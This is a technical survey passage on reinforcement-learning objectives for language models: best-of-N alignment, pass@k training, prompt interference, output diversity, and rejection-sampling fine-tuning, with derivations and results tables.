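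Some of these gains may come from calibration instead of the curve. With a straight line in place of the exponential, the method beat the baselines on single-sample win rate for both dialogue tasks and matched them on summarization. Comparing e^(5u) with e^(10u) gives better evidence for the curve, because both versions use the same calibration. As the calculations had predicted, e^(5u) did better at N = 2 and e^(10u) did better at N = 4.

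The judge was a larger PaLM 2 reward model trained on the same kind of preference data, and its choices matched human choices on 76% to 78% of pairs. Human raters agree with each other about as often on these tasks, but no humans rated the trained models' answers. Calibration took about 29% of total training time.

Another experiment by Balashankar and colleagues is harder to interpret. They planted a misleading phrase in the preferred answers of the reward models' training data, then tested the models on pairs where the worse answer contained the phrase. The calibrated reward models were more accurate. But exact calibration never reverses the order of two answers to the same prompt, so the improvement must come from ties or from how they trained the calibrated models.

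Other researchers have since worked on reducing the compute needed to train for large N. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, draw far fewer samples in training than the system will draw in use, and estimate the best-of-N gradient by extrapolating from the upper tail of that small group. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) measures quantiles against the current policy instead of the base policy, using a running store of 4,000 recent rewards because ranks within a small batch are too noisy. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) covers further procedures, including self-consistency, which samples several solutions and returns the most common answer.

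### Why a concave curve imitates best-of-N

The log of the quantile is concave, and the table shows that it rewards improvement most at low quantiles. Yet training on it reproduces best-of-N sampling, which seems to aim for the highest quantiles. The density of best-of-N explains why.

A base answer's quantile is at most u with probability u, so all N quantiles are at most u with probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the highest one, N·u^(N−1), as *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) shows in a similar derivation. Base answers have density 1 at every quantile, so

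π_BoN(y) = π₀(y) · N·u(y)^(N−1).

The KL-regularized optimum is proportional to π₀(y) exp(f(y)/β). Writing u^(N−1) as exp((N − 1) log u) shows that the two match when

f = log u and β = 1/(N − 1).

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) and *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) both derive this correspondence, in which N sets the strength of the KL penalty. Best-of-2 corresponds to β = 1, and best-of-32 to β of about 0.03.

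Best-of-4 multiplies an answer's probability by 4 at the very top, by 0.5 at the median and by 0.004 at the 10th percentile, so it can cut a probability almost to zero but never raise one more than fourfold. Sessa and colleagues also conclude, from the concavity of the logarithm, that the objective mainly teaches a model to avoid bad answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves that best-of-N raises the average of the worst outcomes, whatever share of them is averaged. With best-of-4, the worst tenth of answers average the 45th percentile of the base policy, up from the 5th, and the best tenth average the 98.7th, up from the 95th.

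The attitude to risk also depends on β, because a small enough β makes even the flat end of the logarithm steep. Training doubles the odds of the top answer relative to the median one at β = 1, but multiplies them by 2³¹, or about 2 billion, at β = 1/31.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) proves a general version for any smooth, increasing function of the quantile u that has a finite value and a positive slope at u = 1. As β shrinks, the optimal policies for all such functions converge, provided that each β is scaled by the function's slope at u = 1. They converge because each policy concentrates near the top quantiles, where its function is approximately a straight line. By this argument, using the quantile itself as the reward approximates best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1. At β = 0.1, the quantile reward raises the probability of the top 23% of base answers,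 and best-of-11 raises that of the top 21%.

The theorem applies to both of InfAlign's exponentials. They approach the same policy as β shrinks, provided the β for e^(10u) is about 485 million times the β for −e^(−10u). At a shared β, they behave very differently. At β = 0.09, the weakest push that Balashankar and colleagues tried, the exact optimum under −e^(−10u) multiplies the odds of a 10th-percentile answer relative to the worst answer by about 1,100, but multiplies the odds of the best answer relative to the median by only 1.08. Under e^(10u), it multiplies the odds of an answer at quantile 1 relative to one at 0.99 by exp(23,000). The KL penalty would then have almost no influence, and the policy would give only answers that beat all 100 stored ones. Either Balashankar and colleagues rescaled the curve, or training stopped well short of the optimum.

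The best-of-N formula needs a correction when a few answers hold much of the probability. If no two answers share a reward, the exact chance that an answer wins is P(≤)^N − P(<)^N, where P(≤) is the chance that a base answer scores at most that answer's reward and P(<) is the chance that it scores strictly less. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 2 and 4, best-of-4 gives shares of 6%, 59% and 34%. The KL is 0.53, while the usual formula for it, log N − (N − 1)/N, gives 0.64. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the usual formula is only an upper bound.

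### Imitating best-of-N or preparing for it

Best-of-N takes N times as much compute as a single sample, so several groups have trained models to give best-of-N quality in one draw, a process called distillation. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models*, show that best-of-N gets almost the highest win rate possible for its KL divergence from the base policy. In the limit where no single answer has much probability, best-of-4 beats the base policy 80% of the time, and the best policy at the same KL beats it 80.4% of the time.

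Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively, using the best-of-N distribution as the target. Half the points on the frontier between quality and KL came from their method, more than from PPO, DPO or BoNBoN. Fine-tuning on best-of-N winners gave a poor trade-off between the two.

Sessa and colleagues repeatedly distill a small best-of-N, such as best-of-2, starting each round from the improved policy. Since the best of two best-of-2 answers is the best of four, M perfect rounds would amount to best-of-2^M. They avoid starting with a large N because errors in the estimated quantiles grow with N and too large an N over-optimizes the reward model. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), the reward score keeps rising with N while mathematics accuracy peaks and then falls.

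A distilled model gets only one attempt to give a good answer, so its failures matter. InfAlign trains a model that will still get N attempts, and under best-of-N its failures matter little as long as one attempt is excellent. In calculations by Balashankar and colleagues at equal KL, the straight line is optimal for a single sample and the logarithm is nearly so, but both do worse than the exponentials for best-of-4 and worst-of-4. The straight line does better than the logarithm for best-of-4 and worse for worst-of-4.

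## Training for the best of k attempts

InfAlign adjusts the reward of each answer separately. Training can also score answers in sets, by drawing k of them from the current policy and counting only the highest reward. The objective is then

max@k = E[max(r(y₁), …, r(y_k))],

where y₁ to y_k are independent answers to the same prompt. With rewards of 0 and 1 this is pass@k, or 1 − (1 − p)^k. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, showed how to estimate both quantities and their gradients from an ordinary training batch.

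### Credit for a set of answers

A batch usually contains more than k answers per prompt. If c of its n answers are correct, the share of possible k-answer sets with at least one correct answer is

ρ(n, c, k) = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Researchers already used this formula to evaluate models, because its average over batches is exactly pass@k. With 2 correct answers out of 16, it estimates pass@8 at 0.77. A tempting shortcut is to put the observed success rate of 1/8 into 1 − (1 − p)^8, which gives 0.66. The shortcut is too low on average because the curve is concave. When n is smaller than k, no unbiased estimate exists.

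A policy gradient multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-probability by a credit. Here the reward belongs to the set, so Walder and Karkhanis give each answer k/n times the average score of the sets that contain it:

- a correct answer gets k/n;
- a wrong answer gets (k/n) · ρ(n − 1, c, k − 1).

In the example, a correct answer gets a credit of 0.50 and a wrong answer gets 0.37. Wrong answers get so much because most sets of eight that contain one also contain a correct answer. This doesn't teach the model to fail, because credit given equally to every answer cancels out on average. Only the difference between the two credits affects what the model learns on average.

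The version that Walder and Karkhanis used in their experiments has the same average gradient but less noise. For each answer, it subtracts from a set's score the best score the set would have had without that answer. A wrong answer then gets no credit, and a correct one gets credit only from sets in which every other answer is wrong. In the example, a correct answer's credit is 0.27.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether rewarding wrong answers helps by itself. During ordinary training, they flipped the rewards of a random 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong answers. Both pass@1 and pass@k got worse, and flipping more rewards made them worse still.

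### Ranking answers within a batch

For graded rewards, the estimate of max@k is a weighted average of the n answers' rewards. If the answers are sorted from lowest to highest reward, the answer in position i is the best member of C(i − 1, k − 1) of the C(n, k) possible sets of k answers, so its weight is C(i − 1, k − 1)/C(n, k). With n = 8 and k = 4, the top answer gets half the weight, the next three get 29%, 14% and 6%, the fifth gets about 1%, and the bottom three get nothing. At k = 1 all eight answers count equally, and at k = 8 only the top one counts.

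These weights depend on an answer's position and not on its reward. They are the finite-sample form of Yaari's curve h(q) = 1 − (1 − q)^k, so larger k means a stronger taste for risk. (Exponential weights, as in the entropic objective, depend on the rewards themselves.)

Walder and Karkhanis illustrate the effect with a policy that draws a number x from a normal distribution with a trainable mean and a fixed standard deviation of 0.1. The reward is x² for x between 0 and 1 and zero outside that range, so it peaks at 1 and drops to zero just above it. For k = 1, the best mean is about 0.86, and about 8% of draws exceed 1. For k = 8, the best mean is about 0.97, and more than a third of draws exceed 1. Those failures do little harm, because one of the eight draws will probably land just below 1.

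This example depends on the fixed standard deviation. If the policy could also shrink its standard deviation, it would put every draw just below 1 for any k.

### Favouring hard prompts

With rewards of 0 and 1, differentiating 1 − (1 − p)^k gives the weight that training puts on a prompt with success probability p:

w(p) = k(1 − p)^(k−1).

The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, the only case where one more correct answer changes the result. The table compares this weight with that of ordinary training (k = 1) and with the idealized GRPO weight that Davis and Recht derived.

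| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pass@2 | 1.98 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| pass@8 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.06 | 0.0000008 |
| GRPO | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |

Training on pass@8 gives more weight than pass@1 to prompts that the model solves less than 26% of the time, and less weight to the rest. At p = 0.5 the weight is close to zero, because at least one of eight attempts already succeeds 99.6% of the time. The weight never exceeds k, whereas the weight from maximizing the logarithm of p has no upper limit.

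Max@k is risk-seeking among samples for one prompt, but pass@k is risk-averse across prompts. It is a concave function of p, the probability that one sample solves the prompt, so it favours an even spread of success. A model that solves each of two prompts 50% of the time has the same pass@1 as one that solves them 10% and 90% of the time, but the first model's pass@8 is 0.996 and the second's is 0.785.

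Chen and colleagues train on a slightly different objective. They treat each set as a single sample and standardize the set scores as GRPO does. By Davis and Recht's argument, this amounts to maximizing 2·arcsin(√pass@k) when there are many samples. Chen and colleagues found that the total size of the credits on a prompt, across right and wrong answers, peaks at 25% accuracy under their pass@k training and at 50% under the ordinary version.

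### When varied answers are worth more

For a single prompt with a known set of correct answers, pass@k increases with p, the probability that an attempt is correct, and doesn't depend on how the policy divides that probability among the correct answers. The same is true of pass@1. A policy that always gives the same correct answer reaches the maximum of 1 for every k, so the optimum for pass@1 is also an optimum for pass@k. People often say that pass@k rewards diversity, because k identical attempts are no better than one, but this is misleading in the single-prompt case.

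Diversity has value when the policy can't tell which answer is right. Suppose the correct answer is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and nothing in the prompt reveals which. A policy that says A with probability q has

pass@1 = 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q),

pass@2 = 0.6[1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.4[1 − q²].

Pass@1 is highest at q = 1, where the policy always says A and is right 60% of the time. The derivative of pass@2 is 1.2(1 − q) − 0.8q, which is zero at q = 0.6, so pass@2 is highest, at 0.76, when the policy says A 60% of the time. Always saying A would leave pass@2 at 0.60, because the second attempt would repeat the first. For k = 8, the best policy is nearly an even split, with A at 51%. Walder and Karkhanis cite a 2022 paper that found that, in general, when the reward is uncertain, the best policy for the expected maximum is random.

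This is another form of the preference for evenness across prompts. A-type and B-type questions are like two prompts that the network can't distinguish, so raising success on one lowers it on the other. The example also depends on the right answer staying the same for all k attempts. If the grader instead picked the right answer independently for each attempt, choosing A 60% of the time and B 40%, the best policy for pass@2 would be to say A twice, which would succeed 84% of the time.

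### Results on mathematics, code and puzzles

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, with 16 answers per prompt. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out problems, averaged over three runs. It includes an earlier method that requires k to equal the number of answers in the batch, and ordinary training with a bonus for randomness (entropy) in the policy.

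| Training objective | Gemma 9B pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@16 | Llama 8B pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 22.2 | 37.1 | 42.6 | 51.2 | 55.4 | 56.8 |
| k = 4 | 21.3 | 41.7 | 47.1 | 49.2 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| k = 8 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 | 48.6 | 59.0 | 61.9 |
| k = 16 (earlier method) | 19.5 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 48.2 | 57.1 | 58.6 |
| k = 1 with entropy bonus | 20.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 | 48.5 | 57.0 | 58.2 |

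Training with k = 8 instead of k = 1 lowered Gemma's pass@1 by 1.5 points and raised its pass@16 by 5.8 points. Training with k = 16 did worse than k = 8 even on pass@16, which it is designed to maximize. Walder and Karkhanis attribute this to noise, since a batch of 16 answers contains only one set of 16.

The pattern was similar on code, where the reward was the share of unit tests passed. Gemma's pass@16 rose from 61.0 to 71.9 and its pass@1 fell from 37.7 to 35.8. Small differences in these results mean little. By definition, each extra attempt must add no more to pass@k than the one before it, but Llama's code scores after k = 1 training rise by 0.07 points with the second attempt and then by about 0.9 with each of the next two. Noise could explain this, since the standard errors are about 0.7 points.

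Walder and Karkhanis tried to avoid the loss of pass@1 by annealing k, which means starting with a large value and lowering it later. They trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The final model matched ordinary training on pass@1 and beat it at every larger k they tested.

The largest gains came on an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that were hard for these models. With k = 1, Gemma found a correct answer at some point in training for 12% of the training puzzles, compared with 84% with k = 8. Its pass@1 on held-out puzzles was 2.0% after training with k = 1 and 26.7% after training with k = 8. Training with k = 8 did not sacrifice pass@1 here because ordinary training (k = 1) had stalled.

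Chen and colleagues also followed pass@k training with ordinary training. On the logic puzzles of the Enigmata benchmark, Qwen2.5 models scored as follows:

| Training | 7B pass@1 | 7B pass@k | 32B pass@1 | 32B pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 21.6 |
| pass@1 only | 12.9 | 21.3 | 45.2 | 56.0 |
| pass@k only | 17.9 | 29.8 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8 | 40.6 | 46.8 | 57.9 |

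Much of the 7B model's improvement comes from cryptography puzzles, where it scored 1.2% after ordinary training and 96.9% after the two-stage schedule. The 32B model reached 95.8% there with ordinary training alone, and the schedule added only 1.6 points to its overall pass@1. As with ARC-AGI-1, pass@k training helped most where ordinary training had got stuck.

### Why single-attempt accuracy can fall

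For any one prompt, the pass@k gradient is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by w(p), which is never negative. Training on pass@k can still lower pass@1. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* attributes this to prompts sharing parameters.

Let J₁ be the average success probability over all prompts. The paper defines the agreement of a prompt x as

a(x) = ∇p(x) · ∇J₁.

If a(x) is negative, a small update that helps on prompt x tends to lower average pass@1. The average of a(x) over prompts equals the squared length of ∇J₁, so it can't be negative. But a small step along the pass@k gradient changes pass@1 in proportion to the average of w(p(x))·a(x), which can be negative if the hard prompts have negative agreement.

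Suppose 90% of prompts have p = 0.6 and an agreement of 1, while the other 10% have p = 0.05 and an agreement of −2. The plain average is 0.7. The weighted average is 0.34 under pass@2 and −0.11 under pass@3. Under pass@8 it is −1.1, because each hard prompt then gets over 400 times the weight of an easy one.

The paper proves that when the weighted average is sufficiently negative, a small enough step raises pass@k and lowers pass@1. It also proves that if the strongly interfering prompts are all harder than the rest, the two gradients always conflict above some k. The paper acknowledges that this condition may not hold. Without any negative agreement, the two gradients cannot conflict.

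To look for such prompts, the researchers measured gradients on MATH for two reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For the 8B model, the average agreement over 464 easy and 86 hard prompts was positive before weighting and negative after. The 7B model showed the same reversal with 627 easy prompts and only 29 hard ones. But the researchers kept only prompts that a model almost always or almost never solved, so the test is better evidence that conflict can happen in real models than of how often it does.

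Full training runs give stronger evidence. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8 for 500 steps in five independent runs. On held-out problems, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients went from slightly positive to −0.25. On MATH and code, Walder and Karkhanis found that pass@1 was lower after pass@k training than after ordinary training, but here it fell below its value before training.

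The gains on ARC-AGI-1 and Enigmata show that such a fall isn't inevitable. Interference can also slow learning on hard prompts. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one hard problem together with an unrelated easy one. With ordinary training, the model quickly mastered the easy problem but progressed much more slowly on the hard one than when it trained on that problem alone. They call this ray interference, a term from earlier work on reinforcement learning. Raising k therefore protects hard prompts from easy ones, but risks making hard prompts interfere with easy ones.

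### Prompts that give no signal

Yu (2025) argues in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR* that pass@k is a useful diagnostic but a poor training objective. On an easy prompt, w(p) is close to zero, so training stops improving an answer that may still be unreliable. On a very hard prompt, w(p) is close to k, but there are usually no correct answers for it to multiply. At p = 0.01, a batch of 16 answers contains a correct one only 15% of the time. Yu adds that the gradient for a given prompt points in the same direction as for pass@1, and that the extra samples become redundant as the policy settles on one solution, because pass@k then approaches pass@1.

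Whether the complaint about easy prompts matters depends on how people will use the model. A prompt with p = 0.5 is almost certain to be solved if the system makes eight attempts and checks them, but it fails half the time if the user sees a single answer. Lowering k during training restores the signal on these prompts. The need for extra samples is also a weak objection, because methods like GRPO already draw a group of answers for each prompt. Walder and Karkhanis used 16 answers for both k = 1 and k = 8. Although changing k doesn't change the direction of the update for each prompt, it can change the combined update across prompts a lot, as the work on interference shows.

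The complaint about very hard prompts is more serious, and Qu and colleagues tested it. They collected problems on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts, even though each attempt could use about 32,000 tokens. Training on pass@k did not make more of these problems solvable. As k increased, the model solved fewer problems and its average reward fell.

Qu and colleagues give two reasons. No weight can help when every answer in the batch is wrong, and when some are correct, the credit that pass@k assigns to wrong answers shrinks the gap between right and wrong. Whether the gap shrinks depends on how an implementation scales its credits. In a batch of eight with one correct answer, raising k from 1 to 4 widens the gap from 0.125 to 0.286 under Walder and Karkhanis's basic formula, but narrows it from 3.0 to 1.1 under Chen and colleagues' standardized version. Chen and colleagues also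 found that larger k slowed their training, and fixed this by raising the learning rate. Smaller updates may therefore explain part of the decline with k, but not the failure to get started.

Qu and colleagues' remedy is to help the model find its first success. They add the opening of a human-written solution to the prompt, choosing the shortest opening that leads to at least one correct answer, and train on both the guided and the original versions of the problem. They don't train the model to imitate the human text. With this method, the model solved 10% more of the hard problems within 16 attempts, without help at test time.

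The results on ARC-AGI-1 and in *POPE* are compatible if pass@k training helps mainly on problems where correct answers are rare but do occur. Ordinary training also seems to do the most damage on these problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces losses of pass@k to prompts that the base model usually gets wrong but can solve with repeated sampling. On these prompts, the model can converge on a common wrong answer during training before it samples a correct one. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that ordinary training made some previously unsolved problems solvable within 256 attempts, but pass@256 could still fall because the model could no longer solve others.

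### Whether outputs stay varied

Walder and Karkhanis found that training with a larger k left the policy with higher entropy. Chen and colleagues found that entropy settled at a low value under ordinary training but stayed high and eventually rose under pass@k training. Their pass@k-trained models also gave more varied wrong answers.

Pass@k doesn't reward variety among correct answers, so the most likely explanation for problems with known answers is that it weakens the training signal early. Once a prompt reaches p = 0.5, pass@8 gives it a sixteenth of the weight that pass@1 does, so training does little to concentrate the policy further. Wrong answers also keep more probability, which helps to explain both the higher entropy and the lower pass@1.

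An improvement in pass@k doesn't show that a model has kept its variety either. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics, once with GRPO and once by fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct answer to each problem. GRPO had the higher pass@1, at 0.63 against 0.57, but both methods reached 0.91 on pass@8 and 0.97 on pass@32. The GRPO model's correct solutions were less varied, with a 15% lower proportion of distinct three-word sequences. The difference remained when Rath and colleagues cut all solutions to the same length.

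Rewarding variety directly may work better than rewarding pass@k. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) compares its own method, which rewards variety directly, with Chen and colleagues' pass@k training. The direct method scored 0.70 and 0.48 on two measures of diversity, compared with 0.44 and 0.20 for pass@k training. These measures are the paper's own, which favours its method. That problem doesn't affect pass@8, which was also higher with the direct method, at 60.8 compared with 56.3. Pass@1 was slightly higher too.

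Pass@k training also leaves in place the cause of collapse that GX-Chen and colleagues identified, which is that a KL penalty keeps equally rewarded answers in their base-policy proportions. The weight w(p) multiplies the credit of every correct answer to a prompt by the same number, so it doesn't change those proportions. GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward itself. To a good answer y they add a bonus of

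β log(π₀(z)/π₀(y)),

where z is another good answer that the base policy gives more often. If y and z had equal rewards, the bonus exactly cancels the base policy's preference for z, and the optimum gives both answers the same probability. At β = 0.05, an answer 100 times rarer than z gets a bonus of 0.23. In their experiments on language models and molecule design, this increased diversity without lowering quality.

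Others look for the cause in different parts of the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to the expected reward, which the KL penalty can only counteract. Its remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) proposes replacing the usual KL penalty with other measures of distance from the base policy. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that reversing the direction of the KL divergence isn't enough, because the reversed penalty can also concentrate the policy on one kind of answer.

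Much of the variety may already be gone before reinforcement learning starts. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much the meaning of answers varied at each stage of training for the open 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, averaged over 15 tasks. The "Think" version first learned to imitate reasoning written by two other models, which removed 62% of the base model's diversity. The later reinforcement learning stage restored about 4 percentage points. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its diversity.

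The effect of reinforcement learning varied by task and starting point. In the "Instruct" version, which had kept more diversity up to that stage, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on grade-school mathematics. Some of the loss in post-training is desirable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer kinds of wrong answer. Karouzos and colleagues separated this out by measuring diversity among correct answers only. By that measure, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% on a set of basic programming problems.

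## Training only on successful samples

Pass@k training uses wrong answers to calculate the credit for right ones. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a simpler method that discards wrong answers. It samples answers from the model, keeps those that pass a check, and fine-tunes the model to raise their log-probability. Whether this encourages risk-seeking depends on how the method weights the kept samples and on why those samples succeeded, even though ignoring failures appears to favor the best outcomes.

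### STaR, RAFT and ReST

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu et al., 2022) used the method to teach GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to reason before answering. Given a few worked examples, the model wrote one explanation and answer for each training question. The researchers kept the explanations that led to the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. The resulting model was 72.5% accurate on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Fine-tuning GPT-J to answer directly gave 60.0%, and fine-tuning a model 30 times as large gave 73.0%.

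The loop stalls when the model stops solving new questions, because failed attempts add nothing to the training data. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by showing the model the correct answer, asking for an explanation that leads to it, and training on the explanation as if there had been no hint. But when Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried such hints in *Beyond Human Data*, they got many more solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning.

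*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to graded rewards. For each prompt, it samples K responses, keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes the current model on these responses. This repeatedly distills best-of-K sampling into the model. Training depends only on how the rewards rank the responses to each prompt, so rescaling the rewards has no effect.

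ReST, which Gulcehre and colleagues introduced in the same year, keeps every sample whose reward is above a threshold. It trains several times on one set of samples, raising the threshold each time. With 0/1 rewards, every threshold between 0 and 1 keeps the same samples, so Singh and colleagues dropped the rising threshold for mathematics and programming problems. They also started each round of fine-tuning from the base model instead of the previous round's model. This worked about as well on the training task and transferred much better to other tasks. Their PaLM 2 models learned more from their own correct solutions than from human-written ones, but the gains shrank after a couple of rounds.

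### Multiplying probabilities by rewards

The theory behind these methods is older than language models. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, gave conditions under which a procedure Hinton had proposed in 1989 always increases the average reward, even when it changes the parameters a lot in one step. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, developed the idea into a method for controlling robot arms.

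Suppose all rewards are positive. For any distribution q over responses, the concavity of the logarithm gives

log E_π[r] = log Σ q(y)·[π(y)r(y)/q(y)] ≥ Σ q(y) log[π(y)r(y)/q(y)].

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the log of the expected reward. Each round has two steps. The first sets q(y) = π_n(y)r(y)/E_{π_n}[r], where π_n is the current policy, which makes the two sides equal at π_n. The second holds q fixed and changes the policy to raise the bound. Only the term Σ q(y) log π(y) depends on the new policy, so this step is imitation with each sample weighted by its reward. Because the two sides are equal at π_n, any policy that raises the bound also raises the expected reward.

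If the policy can be any distribution, the best choice is q itself:

π_{n+1}(y) = π_n(y)·r(y)/E_{π_n}[r].

Each round of training multiplies each response's probability by its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This raises the average reward by the variance of the rewards divided by their mean, so the average stops rising only when every response the policy still gives has the same reward.

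In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 2 and 4 and base probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, one round removes the worst response and leaves the middle one at 67% and the best at 33%. The average reward rises from 1.20 to 2.67. The odds of the best response against the middle one then double every round, and after five rounds in total the best response has a probability of 89%.

After n rounds the policy is proportional to π₀(y)·r(y)^n, or equivalently π₀(y)·exp(n log r(y)). This is the KL-regularized optimum for the concave reward transform log r with β = 1/n, so each further round weakens the KL penalty. If we add 10 to every reward to make them all positive, the odds in the example grow by only a sixth per round, and reaching eight to one takes 23 rounds instead of 5. This sensitivity to a constant shift is awkward for Bradley–Terry rewards, because their zero point is arbitrary.

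With 0/1 rewards, one exact round of training on successful samples produces the base policy with the wrong answers filtered out, and further rounds change nothing. Real training needs more rounds because it has few samples per prompt and the network has to generalize to new prompts.

*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proved that the exact update reaches an optimal policy, including in problems with a sequence of decisions. The result requires positive rewards and a starting policy that gives every action some probability. With finitely many states and actions, the error shrinks at least geometrically. The proof does not cover neural networks, which can't represent every policy.

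### Why averaging over successes follows log p

Plain REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient, with each answer's reward as its credit. Since π∇log π = ∇π, its expected update with 0/1 rewards and success probability p is

Σ over correct y of π(y)∇log π(y) = ∇p.

Davis and Recht asked what happens if the learner averages the gradients of the correct answers and ignores the others. Among correct answers, y appears with probability π(y)/p, so the expected average is

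Σ over correct y of [π(y)/p]·∇log π(y) = ∇p/p = ∇log p.

Discarding failures and dividing by the number of successes changes the objective from p, the probability of success, to log p. The result is exact if the learner keeps sampling until it has a set number of successes, but at p = 0.01 each success takes 100 attempts on average.

Training usually draws a fixed number of answers, M, and skips the prompt if none is correct. An update then happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M, so the weight on the prompt is [1 − (1 − p)^M]/p instead of 1/p. Integrating this weight gives Davis and Recht's finite-sample objective,

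h_M(p) = log p + H_M + Σ (1 − p)^r/r, summed over r from M + 1 to infinity,

where H_M = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M is a constant that doesn't affect training. The sum disappears as M grows. The table shows the weight for different success probabilities.

| Update | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over successes, M = 4 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
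| Average over successes, M = 16 | 15 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Exact log p | 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

With four samples per prompt, the objective is far from log p on hard prompts, because the weight can't exceed M. (GRPO's arcsine curve also favours nearly solved prompts, which this one does not.)

The result depends on dividing by each prompt's own number of successes. If one prompt has four correct answers and another has one, averaging within each prompt gives the two prompts equal weight. Pooling all five answers gives the first prompt four times the weight, and the first update then follows the average of p, as in plain REINFORCE. Davis and Recht cite *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) as an example of averaging over successes, but its loss pools the kept answers. So two methods that both train on correct answers can have different objectives.

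A designer can also choose a curve first and derive the weights from it. For a smooth curve h, Davis and Recht give wrong answers zero weight and weight each correct answer by the slope of h at the success rate of the other M − 1 answers. As M grows, the resulting objective approaches h.

### Whether the choice of curve matters

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these curves to plain p, because a policy that answers every question correctly is best under all of them. They also see no rigorous justification for the logarithm. Maximizing log p is ordinary maximum-likelihood training if each question has only one correct answer, but mathematics problems usually have many correct solutions.

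The argument about the optimum fails when the network can't answer every question correctly. In the earlier case, the right answer is A on 60% of questions and B on 40%, and the model can't tell which kind of question it has. Average p is highest when the model always says A. If it says A with probability q, the average log-probability of success is 0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.6, so the two curves lead to different policies.

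The example doesn't favour the logarithm, though, because the logarithm's policy is right 52% of the time, compared with 60% for the policy that always says A. If users see one answer and every question matters equally, the designer wants to maximize average p. A case for log p needs some other reason, such as faster learning on hard prompts or better coverage over several attempts. MaxRL, a later method designed to increase log p, provides a test of whether it has such benefits.

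### When selection rewards luck

Training only on successful samples does not teach a model to prefer gambles. Its objective is log p, where p is the model's chance of success on a prompt, and this favours success spread evenly across prompts, as pass@k does. A model can learn to prefer gambles only if the same response can earn different rewards by chance, as when a website fails at random.

With linear reward weights, this luck averages out over many samples, so the total weight on a response depends only on its average reward. A filter instead weights a response by its chance of passing the threshold, and exponential weighting uses the average of exp(λr).

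Suppose a safe action always pays 0.6, while a gamble pays 1 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. A policy that chooses each action half the time averages 0.45. Keeping only samples with a reward above 0.9 discards every safe sample, so the model learns to gamble every time and its average falls to 0.3. Weighting each sample by its reward instead raises the share of the safe action to 67% after one round and 80% after two, and the average approaches 0.6 with further rounds. Exponential weights, exp(λ × reward), favour the gamble once λ exceeds about 2.6.

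The action that training favours depends on how selective the filter is. With a threshold of 0.5, the safe action always passes and the gamble passes 30% of the time, so training favours the safe action. A threshold that rises during training, as in ReST, would favour the gamble instead once it rose above 0.6. Selecting samples by rank has the same problem. After one round, the gamble makes up 40% of the kept data if training keeps the best of two samples, and 73% if it keeps the best of eight.

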